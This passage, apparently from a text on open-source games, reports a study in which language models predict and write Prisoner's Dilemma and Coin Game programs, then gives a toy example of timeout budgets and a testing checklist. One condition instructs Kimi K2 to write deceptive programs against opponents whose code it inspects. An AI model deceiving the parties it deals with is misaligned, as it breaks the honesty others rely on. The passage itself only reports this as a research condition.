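A designer can also ask language models to write the opponents. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models could predict a program's behaviour by reading it. They gave twelve models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings.

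The models did worse on programs that randomise, but the correct answers for these programs depend partly on luck. A program that defects at random 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of cooperating for ten rounds in a row. The test also used programs from a public library, written by people who were not trying to mislead these models.

In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. Each program received the opponent's current code as text, which it could search or parse. After each match, the model was given the opponent's program and the results, then wrote a new program. Some instructions told the model simply to maximise its score, some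 told it to do so cooperatively, and some allowed it to deceive. Each pairing of instructions had ten runs of ten matches.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured inspection by tracing how each program used its opponent's source code. Programs relied on the code most in the first match and much less afterwards. However, another model, GPT-4o, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Kimi K2 was evidently doing much of the inspection itself between matches, which left the programs less to do during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and mostly used variants of tit for tat. This works because each match has ten rounds, so a program can respond to earlier moves. A one-shot game has no earlier moves, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well these programs would inspect an opponent there.

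One program in the Coin Game contained a copy of the movement rule from its opponent's previous program and used it to predict the opponent's next step. This method takes little computation and can't cause an endless chain of simulations, but the prediction may be wrong if the opponent has changed its rule since the last match.

The instructions to deceive did not give Kimi K2 a large advantage over its opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to model how a population of agents would change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

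In a separate experiment, another model, DeepSeek-V3, was prompted to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Pairs of independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over 20 rounds. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat when the code analysis was inconclusive, so two programs that never managed to analyse each other could produce the same result.

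Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner give no time limit for the programs and no rule for scoring code that crashes. In the prompt for the similarity experiment, they ask only for reasonably efficient analysis, so it is unclear whether slow or broken programs affected the scores.

### How the choice of opponents can decide the result

A test of a budgeted program should report more detail than a final score, as a small example shows. Suppose we want to choose between BudgetBot, which defects after a timeout, and TrustingBot, which cooperates after one. We test both against three kinds of opponent. Slow Cooperator and Slow Defector move at step 2,000, as before. Patient BudgetBot is a BudgetBot that can simulate 3,000 steps, so it reaches the tested program's fallback action and copies it.

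The first pool has four Slow Cooperators, four Slow Defectors and two Patient BudgetBots. The second has two Slow Cooperators, two Slow Defectors and six Patient BudgetBots. The table gives the average payoff per game.

| Program tested | Step budget | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BudgetBot | 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| TrustingBot | 1,000 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| BudgetBot | 2,500 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
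| TrustingBot | 2,500 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

With 1,000 steps, BudgetBot wins in the first pool and TrustingBot in the second. BudgetBot gains 1 from each slow program by defecting after a timeout, but it loses 2 against each Patient BudgetBot. With 2,500 steps, TrustingBot wins in both pools. BudgetBot's score falls because it now detects that the Slow Cooperators cooperate and no longer defects against them.

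TrustingBot looks safe with the larger budget only because neither pool contains a defector that waits longer than 2,500 steps. Such a program would earn 4 against TrustingBot. The designer could see this risk from the timeout rate. With 1,000 steps, every game in both pools causes a timeout. With 2,500 steps, 20% of the games in the first pool and 60% in the second still do, so the fallback action still matters.

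### A checklist for testing

- Vary the budget. Include one too small for any inspection to finish, and change the opponents' limits separately from the tested program's. Count steps instead of seconds, so that the results don't depend on the computer and a program can't use up the budget by sleeping.
- Include slow defectors and slow cooperators with the same running times. Put some just above the budget and others well above it.
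- Swap the fallback action and leave everything else unchanged. If no move changes, the test has revealed nothing about the choice of fallback.
- Report how often timeouts occur in each pairing, and count crashes separately.
- Play each program against an exact copy and a copy with one extra space. Repeat any game that involves randomness.
- Remove each opponent in turn and see whether the ranking changes. Then show the design to someone else and ask them to write a program that beats it.
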